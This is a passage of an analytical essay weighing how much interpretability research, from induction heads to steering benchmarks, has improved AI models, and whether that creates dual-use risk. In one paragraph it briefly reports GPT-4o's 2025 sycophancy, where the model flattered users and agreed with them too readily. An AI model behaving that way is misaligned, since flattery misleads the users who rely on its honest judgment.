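Fu and colleagues' scores support a more modest account of what the finding achieved. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both recall tasks but had worse perplexity, so success on these tasks does not reliably predict success on real text. Adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces lowered its perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8, close to the H3 hybrid's 19.6. An engineer who had never heard of induction heads could therefore have got most of the H3 hybrid's gain by adding a little attention. The finding made the largest difference to the model that used no attention.

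### From H3 to Hyena and Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the recall tests harder. They used these tests, which they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, to identify the properties of attention that a replacement requiring less computation would need. These included an operation that changes with the input and the ability to connect tokens at any distance without needing more parameters for longer texts. Their design, Hyena, alternates multiplications like H3's with *long convolutions*, which combine tokens from the whole text using weights that depend on the distance between them. A small network generates these weights, so longer texts don't require more parameters.

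On associative recall with 131,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, Hyena scored 97.2%, while H3, designed for recall a few months earlier, scored 0.6%. At 64,000 tokens, Hyena scored 100% and a Transformer scored 26.7%. Poli and colleagues trained small two-layer models for this task, so the results do not mean that large Transformers cannot recall facts from long texts.

The gains on ordinary language were smaller. With 355 million parameters and 15 billion tokens of training text, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, compared with 9.1 for a GPT model of the same size. Poli and colleagues report that Hyena needed 20% less computation, although their totals of 3.93 × 10¹⁹ and 4.77 × 10¹⁹ operations give a reduction closer to 18%. Hyena was about 100 times as fast as an optimised form of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but it only became faster somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000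 tokens.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, went back to the fixed *A*, *B* and *C* and argued that multiplications like H3's were only a partial remedy, because they do not change how information moves along the sequence. In Mamba, the current token determines *B*, *C* and the size of the update step. The simplest version has a state of one number and a gate *g*, which the layer computes from the current token and which lies between 0 and 1:

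*x*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *x*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *u*ₜ

If the state is 5 and the next input is 9, a gate of 0 leaves the state at 5 and a gate of 1 replaces it with 9. The layer can therefore skip a filler word and keep a name as long as needed. Gu and Dao call this *selection*.

Gu and Dao tested selection on two tasks. In selective copying, a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. An ordinary state-space layer scored 18.3%, and the same layer with selection scored 97.0%. H3 scored 57.0%. For the second task, induction, they trained a two-layer Mamba model on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million, some 4,000 times as long. No other model generalized beyond twice its training length, although memory limits kept the researchers from testing the attention models beyond 16,384 tokens.

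Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on six standard tests of language understanding and reasoning. Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data, averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Gu and Dao also report that Mamba generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design. Gu and Dao's own account supports this, saying that the selective copying and induction tasks gave them the intuition for selection. They describe induction as a task from the "mechanistic interpretability lens" that predicts in-context learning surprisingly well. But selective copying came from research on recurrent networks. It adapts a memory test from 2016, and other researchers had already used it in 2019 under the name "denoising".

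### Would these designs have come anyway?

Much of what went into H3 and Mamba existed before anyone had described an induction head. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Gu and Dao point out that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of their selection mechanism. The speed of H3 and Mamba also depends on algorithms that use GPU memory efficiently, and interpretability contributed nothing to those.

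The three papers are also not independent. Tri Dao co-wrote all three, and Fu and colleagues thank Albert Gu for discussing H3's architecture. The papers are better evidence that one circle of researchers found induction heads useful than that the whole field did.

Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to care about recall. Researchers have invented many toy tasks, and a designer can't optimise for all of them. The work on induction heads suggested that recall was connected to an ability that makes large language models useful. H3 and Mamba probably arrived sooner because of this work, but people were already working hard on alternatives to attention that need less compute, and could have reached similar designs by trial and error. It is unclear how much time the work saved.

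The original finding clearly came from mechanistic interpretability, but the work that followed was more ordinary. Fu and colleagues turned the finding into a test of outputs, which a designer could use without looking inside a trained model. They found that existing models failed the test and built a layer that passed.

H3 got the attention of safety researchers because it was a real example of what had been a theoretical worry. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), Wache argued that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, and that such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art. The case still made her take the downsides of publishing interpretability research more seriously, because it showed that understanding systems better can help people build more capable ones.

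One commenter under her post thought the case should not change anyone's mind much. The commenter wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability for their advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. The commenter cited Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computation eventually beat designs that build in human insight. A reply to a request for exceptions listed residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, layer normalisation, and better ways of encoding token positions.

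### Where these architectures stand in 2026

The H3, Hyena and Mamba models described above all have fewer than 3 billion parameters and date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how the designs would compare with the best models of 2026. Transformers have kept their lead. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues still call them the dominant architecture for natural language processing in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). This fits Wache's prediction so far, although the makers of the strongest commercial models rarely publish enough about their architectures for outsiders to check.

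Researchers still use the induction task to test state-space models. *Geometric SSM* (2025) uses it to compare a new design with Mamba's selection mechanism, and adds a harder version in which the trigger is a sequence of tokens. Mamba's selection depends on the current token alone, which makes such a trigger difficult to recognise. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) also uses triggers and answers of several tokens.

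Interpretability researchers have also begun to study Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs a longer context than a Transformer to do so. Mamba has to build up the information in its state step by step, whereas an attention head can copy a token immediately.

Muşat and colleagues studied how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer Transformer. They found that the training time required grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make the head take about four times as long to appear. Their result explains how a known mechanism arises and may eventually help people train models more cheaply, but it hasn't yet improved performance.

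### Attention sinks and outlier activations

A second architectural case involves *attention sinks*, tokens that carry little information but receive a large share of the attention. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Trained models often put much of it on an attention sink, typically the first token in the text.

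Suppose a head looks at three tokens and gives each a match score of −5, meaning that none is relevant. Softmax still gives each of them a third of the weight, because it considers only how the scores compare with one another. A designer can change this by adding 1 to the denominator:

weight on position *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [1 + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)]

The three weights now add up to about 2%, and the head can in effect abstain.

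Trained models also produce *outlier activations*, which are far larger than the rest. These make it harder to store a model's numbers accurately in fewer bits, which engineers do to save memory. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels. If it has to cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000 because of a single outlier, the levels are nearly 8 apart, and every activation between −1 and 1 is rounded to the same value.

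Potts says that sustained study of attention sinks and outlier values has led to numerous fundamental improvements. He also credits the discovery of register tokens with improving vision Transformers. Registers are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, and the model stores information in them that it would otherwise store in the image's own tokens. Potts reports no measured gain for any of these changes, so they are much weaker evidence about the size of the benefit than the scores for H3 and Mamba.

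Engineers would probably have tackled outliers without interpretability research, because anyone who tries to compress a model runs into them. Whether the work on outliers counts as interpretability is also debatable. Potts admits that much of it may have been ad hoc analysis mixed with intuition, but he counts it anyway. He makes the same argument about position encodings. Early Transformers marked each token with its absolute position, which did not scale well to long texts. Researchers studied what the models had learned, identified the limitation, and devised encodings that helped make today's very long contexts possible.

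The definition is so broad that Potts's conclusion is hard to dispute, since nobody improves a model without examining one. It also covers an engineer who lowers the learning rate after the loss jumps. Someone deciding whether to fund circuit analysis, or whether to worry about publishing it, needs to know what that kind of research has contributed, and the history of position encodings isn't enough to show that.

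### Training a model by editing its representations

Interpretability has also influenced how developers adapt a finished model to a new task. Retraining all its parameters is expensive, so many use LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent its correction as the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, so the developer trains only 65,536 numbers.

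*Representation finetuning*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It changes the activations while the model runs, much as steering does, but it learns what change to make by training to reduce the model's errors on the new task.

Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired the method, and they list it among the cases where researchers have both specified an action precisely and demonstrated its usefulness. The connection is plausible because, if a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, a small change along a few directions might be enough to alter what the model does. Without the earlier research on representations, there would be less reason to expect this. But many people were looking for alternatives that took fewer resources than full retraining, and one of them might have tried changing the activations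 simply because nobody had explored that option. The training is ordinary optimisation, and a developer can use the method without knowing what any of the learned changes mean.

### Finding harmful training data

The clearest example of the third route, better tools for finding and fixing faults, comes from robotics. Many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, some of which make their performance worse. Agia and colleagues (2025) built CUPID to identify these harmful demonstrations. According to Orgad and colleagues, it achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

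CUPID relies on *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, but with 10,000 examples that would mean 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from the model that already exists. If θ stands for the model's parameters and *n* for the number of training examples, then removing example *z* changes θ by approximately:

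(1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, which measures how much that loss changes when the parameters change slightly. *H* describes the curvature of the average loss over the training data, or how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model learns a single parameter by minimising its average squared error on 100 examples. Ninety-nine have the value 5, and one was mistyped as 105. The model learns the average, which is 6. For squared error, the formula for estimating the effect of removing an example reduces to the parameter's value minus the example's, divided by 100. It predicts that removing the mistyped example would change the parameter by (6 − 105)/100, or −0.99. The true change is −1. Removing any other example would change it by only about 0.01, so an engineer can see which example to check.

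To decide whether an example is harmful, the engineer also needs a measure of success, such as the error on a separate test set. Multiplying the estimated change in the parameters by the gradient of the test error estimates how much that error would rise or fall. These estimates are rougher in a large neural network than in the toy example, because the loss has a more complicated shape and engineers can only approximate *H*.

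Orgad and colleagues give several other uses. Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to detect mislabelled examples, and so improved accuracy. Han and colleagues (2020) used them to expose misleading patterns in training data. Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to prompts, to work out which examples in a prompt helped a language model and which hurt it. They built on a finding that Transformers seem to run something like a learning algorithm internally when they learn from a prompt, so in this case a discovery about the mechanism did contribute to the tool.

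CUPID is interpretability in the broad sense, since it explains a robot's behaviour by tracing it to particular demonstrations. It isn't mechanistic interpretability as Barez and colleagues define it, because it doesn't identify which computations inside the network produce the behaviour.

Simpler methods might have produced part of the gain. Robot demonstrations often repeat one another, so a robot trained on a smaller set chosen at random could perform better than expected. A person could also watch the recordings and discard the clumsy ones. The 33% figure is impressive to the extent that CUPID beats these methods with the same amount of data. Its advantage should be greatest when a demonstration looks competent to a person but teaches the robot something unhelpful.

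### Faster debugging

Hobbhahn and Chan expected interpretability to also help engineers with everyday development. If engineers could reliably detect whether a network had learned a concept, they could adjust its training sooner. Suppose a team wants to try ten training recipes on one cluster, and each takes three days, for a total of 30 days. If a probe can identify the eight worst recipes after six hours of training each, the first stage takes 2.5 days and finishing the other two takes 5.5, for a total of 8 days. A quick test of the model's answers would save just as much time if it picked out the same eight recipes, so the probe is useful only when the activations reveal a problem before the outputs do.

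Potts gives an early example of a gain from this kind of inspection. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions back to its input, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, then the leading image-recognition benchmark. Because the same researchers built the tool, examined the model and improved the design, it's easier to see what the analysis contributed.

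A more recent fault, the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, turned out differently. The model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Potts, who is generally optimistic about interpretability, reports that people detected the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or traced the fault to particular activations. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful role in this repair, he would have been convinced that it could work for safety. The repair would then have been an equally good example of interpretability improving a product.

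## How much performance interpretability has delivered in measured comparisons

People chose to describe H3, CUPID and the other cases so far because they worked. An engineer deciding between a steering tool and a better prompt needs a comparison of several methods on the same tasks that includes the failures.

### Steering and detection on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison on two open models from Google, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse-autoencoder features and set two tasks. In the steering task, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the researchers try to make it bring in a given concept, such as baseball, while still following the instruction. In the detection task, they try to separate texts that contain the concept from texts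 that don't.

Another language model grades each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A perfect reply scores 2. A baseball poem in slightly broken English, with grades of 2, 2 and 1, scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the whole score is 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "baseball" until the text is incoherent.

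For the prompting entry, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and Wu and colleagues put it before the request. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models, except for full finetuning, which they ran only on the smaller model.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (representation finetuning) | 0.741 | – |
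| Full finetuning | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting steered best, finetuning came next, and most of the interpretability methods were far behind. The exception was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark and which learns a single direction for both tasks. Prompting led only on the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and the finetuning method LoReFT scored 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored about 0.71. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but bigger models usually follow instructions better, so prompting may well be further ahead on the models that companies sell.

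How badly interpretability did depends partly on whether it gets credit for LoReFT. The table groups LoReFT with finetuning because researchers train it on examples, like any other finetuning method. But it is a form of representation finetuning, which Orgad and colleagues trace to interpretability findings. If that history is right, a method that grew out of interpretability came second.

Interpretability methods did better at detection. Subtracting one average from another, as in the sleeper-agent detector, gave the best result. It narrowly beat asking a language model whether the concept was present, and it needs much less computation. But a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's internals, reached 0.914. Texts about baseball tend to contain words like "pitcher", so these concepts are easy to detect from the words alone. A monitor for deception would have to work on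 text without such clues, and the AxBench scores are weak evidence of whether these methods can do that.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but the worst for steering, so a company with a good tool for monitoring a model can't necessarily use it to control the model.

### Later results on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because the features were poorly labelled. Wu and colleagues used labels generated by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts tagged "baseball" and inactive in the rest. They kept only the 50 best matches, and also dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. To steer the model, they fixed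 the chosen feature at a high value on every token. They tried 20 values for each feature and picked the best.

On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. That is a large improvement, but they still fall well short of prompting, whose score also rose with the new labels. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the feature scores come from Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler. If simpler labels helped prompting, they might have helped LoRA too.

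Jørgensen and Hansen also started from the features and looked for concepts that fitted them, whereas a customer would start from a concept. If a bank wants its assistant to be more cautious about tax advice, it needs a feature for caution about tax advice, and the autoencoder may not have learned one.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that feature steering had mostly caught up with prompting when they looked only at the grade for including the concept. The remaining gap must therefore come from replies that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. They call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled damage*", think this makes it less useful in production, and recommend it more for research. If turning up the "baseball" feature produces poems about baseball, a researcher has causal evidence that the label is right. This improves understanding of the model, but researchers would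 still have to find a way to use it to improve performance.

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), human judges compared replies in pairs. A prompt containing a few examples won most often, and prompting also came first in AxBench. Steering vectors added at selected layers came second, ahead of two kinds of finetuning, so the order of the methods below prompting is less settled than AxBench suggests.

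*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents the main challenge to prompting. It describes how to train activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, and reports that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. If other groups confirm this, Wu and colleagues' ranking will no longer hold for the best steering methods. The result would still depend heavily on prompting, since the method learns from the effects of prompts.

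AxBench also leaves out many possible side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that it checks for unwanted changes only through instruction following and fluency. Steering could make a model worse at arithmetic without changing its AxBench score. Other researchers have since found trade-offs between steering a model's behaviour and preserving its capabilities, and that the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. These findings matter more than the average score to a developer who wants performance, because a product has to keep doing everything else it did before.

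### What other researchers do with interpretability findings

AxBench compares tools, so it can't measure the kind of influence that induction heads had on H3, where a finding gave other researchers an idea. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for that kind of influence across natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

Mosbach and colleagues built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of all the 2018 to 2023 papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading natural language processing conferences, plus the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. Both conferences have had a separate track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict from titles and abstracts which of the other papers would have belonged to it. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not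 work on interpretability, and sorted 556 papers by theme.

Among conference papers whose track is known for certain, 63% of the citations to interpretability papers come from outside the interpretability track. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper.

Researchers cite influential interpretability papers most often for background, less often for a method, and least often to compare results. Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets. For 28 of them, the database they used recorded no strong influence from any interpretability paper. They conclude that researchers acknowledge interpretability findings in such highly cited work, but that the findings probably do not drive it. Orgad and colleagues, who include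 Mosbach, later summarised the study more harshly, saying that the impact is mostly conceptual and that researchers citing interpretability papers mostly do not credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

The original study's findings are more favorable to interpretability than this summary suggests. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that the database marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and more than 33% of them proposed a new method. For example, several new ways of choosing the examples in a prompt draw on an earlier analysis of what such examples do. Interpretability papers therefore lead to new methods, but those methods seldom become the field's most famous ones. The count also doesn't show how well the methods work, because the researchers sorted the papers by title and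 abstract and did not compare their results.

The study also defines interpretability very broadly, to include any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, even if it looks only at outputs. Its examples of practical influence include methods for reducing bias that draw on datasets of stereotypes. These methods are useful, but developing them didn't require examining the inside of a neural network. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of careful analysis in general than for the value of research on circuits or sparse autoencoders.

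In the survey, most people agreed that the previous five years of progress would have been slower without interpretability research, but most disagreed that it would have been impossible. The people who worked on interpretability, or read the most of it, rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know it better, although Mosbach and colleagues suggest that outsiders read only the best papers while insiders also read the average ones. When asked about subfields, 72% called interpretability very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning. For the engineering of large language models, where one would expect to find improvements to the strongest models, 31% said it was not important at all, the highest share for any subfield in the survey.

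### What citations cannot show

Citation counts can neither support nor refute the claim that interpretability is quietly improving commercial models. A company whose engineers rescue a training run with a probe has little reason to publish that, and a competitor who reads about the probe can use it without citing anyone. The survey doesn't fill this gap. It reached 27 researchers in industry but only one practitioner who was not a researcher, and PhD students made up 41% of the sample.

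Citations can also overstate influence. Researchers often add them after finishing the work, to relate it to earlier research or to satisfy a reviewer. A paper may cite an analysis of a problem but solve the problem with a method that is not based on that analysis.

Mosbach and colleagues started from the ACL and EMNLP conferences and left out the main machine-learning conferences. They acknowledge that much mechanistic interpretability research appears in blog posts by companies such as Anthropic or on forums such as LessWrong. Their sample also ends in 2023, before most of the work on steering with sparse autoencoders. The study therefore mostly covers the period and the kind of research that matter least to the current dispute.

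### When interpretability costs performance

The results so far concern tools applied to finished models. Researchers can also design a model to be understandable from the start, but this usually makes it worse at its task, as Casper observed in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*.

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Orgad and colleagues mention as a way to give experts control, show how the loss can arise. The network must first express its input in terms of concepts that people have defined, then reach its answer from those concepts alone. A model that reads chest X-rays might have to report whether there is fluid in the lung and whether the heart is enlarged before it makes a diagnosis. A doctor can check and correct each of these findings. But if a faint texture in the image also predicts the disease and nobody has defined it as a concept, the model has to discard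 information that an ordinary network would have used.

Casper gave no figures, and the size of the loss evidently varies, since Anthropic's SoLU caused almost none. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on the use. A hospital might give up one percentage point of accuracy for a diagnosis its doctors can check. A company competing on benchmark scores probably would not, and if the interpretable design needed twice the computation to match an ordinary model, the company could instead use that computation for a larger ordinary model.

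Monitoring avoids this loss in performance because a probe doesn't change the model's answers. Steering still causes a similar loss, although it arises after training, as with the weaker replies in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments.

The trade-off counts against the hope that understandable models will also perform best. It also weakens the dual-use objection, because a technique that makes a model less capable is unlikely to advance the frontier.

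### The challenge to name one advance

In a 2023 online argument about whether safety and capabilities research can be separated, one side claimed that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, of a type known to speed up capabilities. A commenter on the other side replied that it was not enough for such an effect to be conceivable, and asked for a single example of a substantial advance in the state of the art that transparency research had decisively influenced. The commenter said that transparency research had so far produced almost no capability externalities.

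The challenger defended interpretability by citing the fact that it hadn't improved models as evidence that it was safe to pursue. People usually raise that fact as a complaint.

Another commenter suggested Hyena, but it has not replaced the Transformer, so it meets the challenge only if "state of the art" can mean the best model of a less successful kind.

Potts gives a longer list in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Besides the cases already described, including attention sinks, he says that causal abstraction, a theory for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, improved the steering of language models. Zeiler and Fergus's image classifier is the best answer to the challenge, although it is more than a decade old and much simpler than today's models. The strongest models adopted position encodings, but the research behind them counts as interpretability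 only under a generous definition.

Potts anticipates this last objection from some skeptics, who say that interpretability is only analysis and that the improvement afterwards is something else. He answers that they have defined the field too narrowly, because its best techniques tend to be ones people can use directly to improve a model. His answer is reasonable up to a point, since research deserves some credit for what others build from it, as physics does for the transistor. But the challenge was to show *decisive* influence, and nobody can judge that without some idea of what would have happened without the interpretability research.

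Potts is optimistic about interpretability, but he is a more credible witness for having co-authored AxBench, which found that simple methods beat most of the interpretability techniques it tested. In his essay, he advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models, which implies that the existing ones are not enough. He also advises it to diversify away from AI safety, where he finds the record weaker still. He says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

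The challenger also proposed settling such arguments by measurement. Researchers would record a safety score, such as success at detecting hidden triggers, and a general score, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, before and after an intervention. If only the safety score rose, the work would count as having no capability externality. This is a sensible test of a tool, but it would miss influence through ideas. Olsson and colleagues' paper describing induction heads would have passed because it did not make any model more accurate, but within a year Fu and colleagues had used it to help build H3.

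### What a small gain means for each side

Supporters of performance work have to explain why a developer should use interpretability when a prompt takes minutes to write and usually works better. They can do this for some problems, since an engineer can't find out by prompting which demonstrations are spoiling a robot's training, or that an X-ray classifier has learned to recognise hospitals. But these examples don't show that understanding a model is generally a good way to improve it. Nor do they give much support to a safety-only goal, since the safety record that Potts describes is no better.

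The same results make the dual-use objection less pressing. Steering and sparse autoencoders mostly do worse than a well-written prompt, so a typical project on them adds little performance. In the score *s* − *hp*, if the performance gain *p* is close to zero, the harm is small unless *h*, the safety lost per unit of gain, is very large.

Average results are a weaker guide to rare discoveries. One finding about superposition might matter more than a hundred steering papers, and Hobbhahn and Chan expect better tools to affect capabilities more than today's have. That possibility encourages people who want better models and worries people who fear them, but both groups have to rely on much the same few cases as evidence. A researcher who cites H3 in a grant application as proof that interpretability improves models can't consistently dismiss it when asked about the risks.

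## The dual-use objection: from better models to less time for safety

A more capable model does no harm simply by being more capable. For the dual-use objection to succeed, somebody has to use the improvement to build a system that people cannot control, and build it sooner than they otherwise would have. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Research that explains how models work produces ideas or tools that can make models more capable.
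2. Developers adopt them.
3. Dangerous systems therefore arrive sooner.
4. The same research does not improve safety by enough to make up for the lost time.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should think the research does more harm than good. In the score *s* − *hp*, the premise about earlier arrival implies that *h* is positive, and the premise about safety is that *hp* exceeds *s*. Four 2023 versions of the argument differ mainly in how they treat the last premise.

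### Four versions from 2023

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and Mckernon argue that interpretability research can raise existential risk, because a model that people understand better is easier to improve and more powerful AI carries more of that risk. Their example is DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which identified a new pattern in how the size of a model should grow with the available computing power. DeepMind used the pattern to train a model that outperformed its competitors, and other companies could apply it too. The example illustrates well how developers adopt an insight, but it is a poor example of interpretability because the researchers found the pattern by training many models and comparing their losses, and did not need to know what happened inside any of them.

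Shovelain and Mckernon want researchers to weigh each project separately. They think working out what an AI values is much safer than working out how it plans, since somebody could use knowledge of how it plans to make it plan better. They are most worried about AI systems that interpret themselves. GPT-4 had already explained the behaviour of individual neurons in the older model GPT-2. A model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself rapidly.

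Soares is mainly concerned with the order in which discoveries come. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he wanted it to grow. But he expected that if it ever succeeded enough to affect humanity's chances, researchers would come across serious capability improvements first. He accepted that open publication could bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of survival, though he suspected it would not. He thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private, and he left the final judgement about harms and benefits to interpretability researchers. He supports their work, so he is not a good source to cite for the view that it does more harm than good.

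Segerie went further, arguing under the heading "Interpretability May Be Overall Harmful" that safety might not gain enough. He expected people to find it easier to turn advanced interpretability into cheaper, faster models than into better oversight, because a developer who makes a model faster can measure the improvement immediately, but nobody has a clear measure of safety.

Segerie's example is the *logit lens*, a technique that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as though the model had ended there. A safety researcher might use it to see at which layer a prediction changes. An engineer can use it to save computation. If a 40-layer model's prediction for the next word stops changing by layer 20, skipping the other 20 layers saves roughly half the work for that word. Segerie wrote that the concrete application of the logit lens was this kind of acceleration,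 not a system for detecting deception. But he noted that the acceleration paper he had in mind does not cite the logit lens, although its method is very similar. Its authors may have had the idea independently. If so, the example shows that one technique can serve both purposes, but not that interpretability research led to the acceleration method any sooner.

Segerie also described harms that would remain even if interpretability never improved a model, so researchers cannot escape them by avoiding performance work. Interpretability can give people a false sense of control, and he cited research showing that most techniques for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classifier are generally misleading. He also suspected that some safety research mainly helps large companies make their capabilities work look legitimate.

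Nicholas Kross judged research by whether it gives people more control over an AI system. He considered a project dangerous if it helps people understand a model's thinking better but gives them no reliable way to change it, and less dangerous if people use it to steer the model. A passenger in a self-driving car about to hit a wall gains nothing from a better estimate of the angle of impact. In a passage that Segerie quotes, Kross concluded that ruin would tend to become more likely if people concerned about alignment kept going into interpretability. He also acknowledged that in practice, developers often seemed to ignore interpretability or get little use from it.

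His rule has an odd result when applied to the sleeper-agent detector. That probe changed nothing in the model, but it could have led a developer not to release it, which is a kind of control. Hobbhahn and Chan rank the research in almost the opposite order. They consider probes and similar detection methods less risky because these rarely have a major effect on how people build models.

Segerie has since withdrawn much of his argument. In his later review of the post, he gave rough probabilities that his old claims had been correct. He gave 10% to 30% to the claim that successful interpretability could be harmful by helping capabilities, adding that he was probably wrong, and less than 10% to the claim that the world was not coordinated enough for public interpretability research. He wrote that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, that it seemed easier to use it to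 delete capabilities than to add them, and that even useful sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't boost them much. He still leaned towards thinking he was right about exaggerated results and safety washing. He also wrote that he wouldn't be that surprised if interpretability one day unlocked a completely new paradigm that needed much less data.

### How much sooner?

None of these writers estimated how much time a given improvement would cost. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the efficiency of AI training grows *r*-fold every year, so that developers can reach a fixed level of capability with 1/*r* of the computation they needed a year earlier. A discovery then multiplies efficiency by *g*, once. Ordinary progress would have taken *t* years to produce the same improvement, where *rᵗ* = *g*, so:

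time saved = ln(*g*) / ln(*r*)

| One-off gain in efficiency | Time saved if *r* = 3 | Time saved if *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (*g* = 1.1) | 32 days | 19 days |
| Twofold (*g* = 2) | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenfold (*g* = 10) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

Both values of *r* are illustrative assumptions. The faster the field is already moving, the less time a single discovery saves.

Hyena uses about 18% less computation, so *g* is about 1.21 and the time saved is about 64 days if *r* is 3. The actual saving was smaller, because this estimate assumes that the developers of the strongest models adopted Hyena, that its advantage held in models hundreds of times larger, and that interpretability deserves all the credit.

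The formula also leaves out the growth in computing power from developers buying more chips every year. If efficiency triples each year and training computation quadruples, their product grows twelvefold a year. A discovery that raises efficiency tenfold then brings a dangerous system forward by about 11 months instead of 2.1 years.

The effect shrinks further if somebody else would soon have found the same thing. Suppose that, without the interpretability research, another team would have made the tenfold discovery a year later. If a dangerous system still needs five years of progress, the discovery barely changes its arrival date, because after the first year developers have the same knowledge in either case. But if the discovery lets developers build the system in six months, when they would otherwise have had to wait a year for the rediscovery, the research leaves six months less for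 safety work.

The loss can't be greater than the year between the two discoveries. Suppose the first discovery had never happened. When the other team made its discovery, developers would know everything they would have known a year earlier with the first one, plus whatever else was learned in that year. From then on they would be at most a year behind, even if better models speed up later research. A discovery can therefore save developers years only if it is large and nobody else was about to make it. Someone making the objection has to show that a paper influenced a better architecture, as the work on induction heads influenced H3, and also estimate how long the improvement would have taken without that paper.

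### What the lost time is worth

Time matters here because safety researchers could have used it. Let *T* be the number of years until a dangerous system would have arrived, and Δ the number of years lost. Let *b* be the proportion by which the new finding speeds up safety research. Without the finding, safety researchers get *T* years of work done. With it, they get the equivalent of (1 + *b*)(*T* − Δ) years, and they come out ahead if:

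*b* > Δ / (*T* − Δ)

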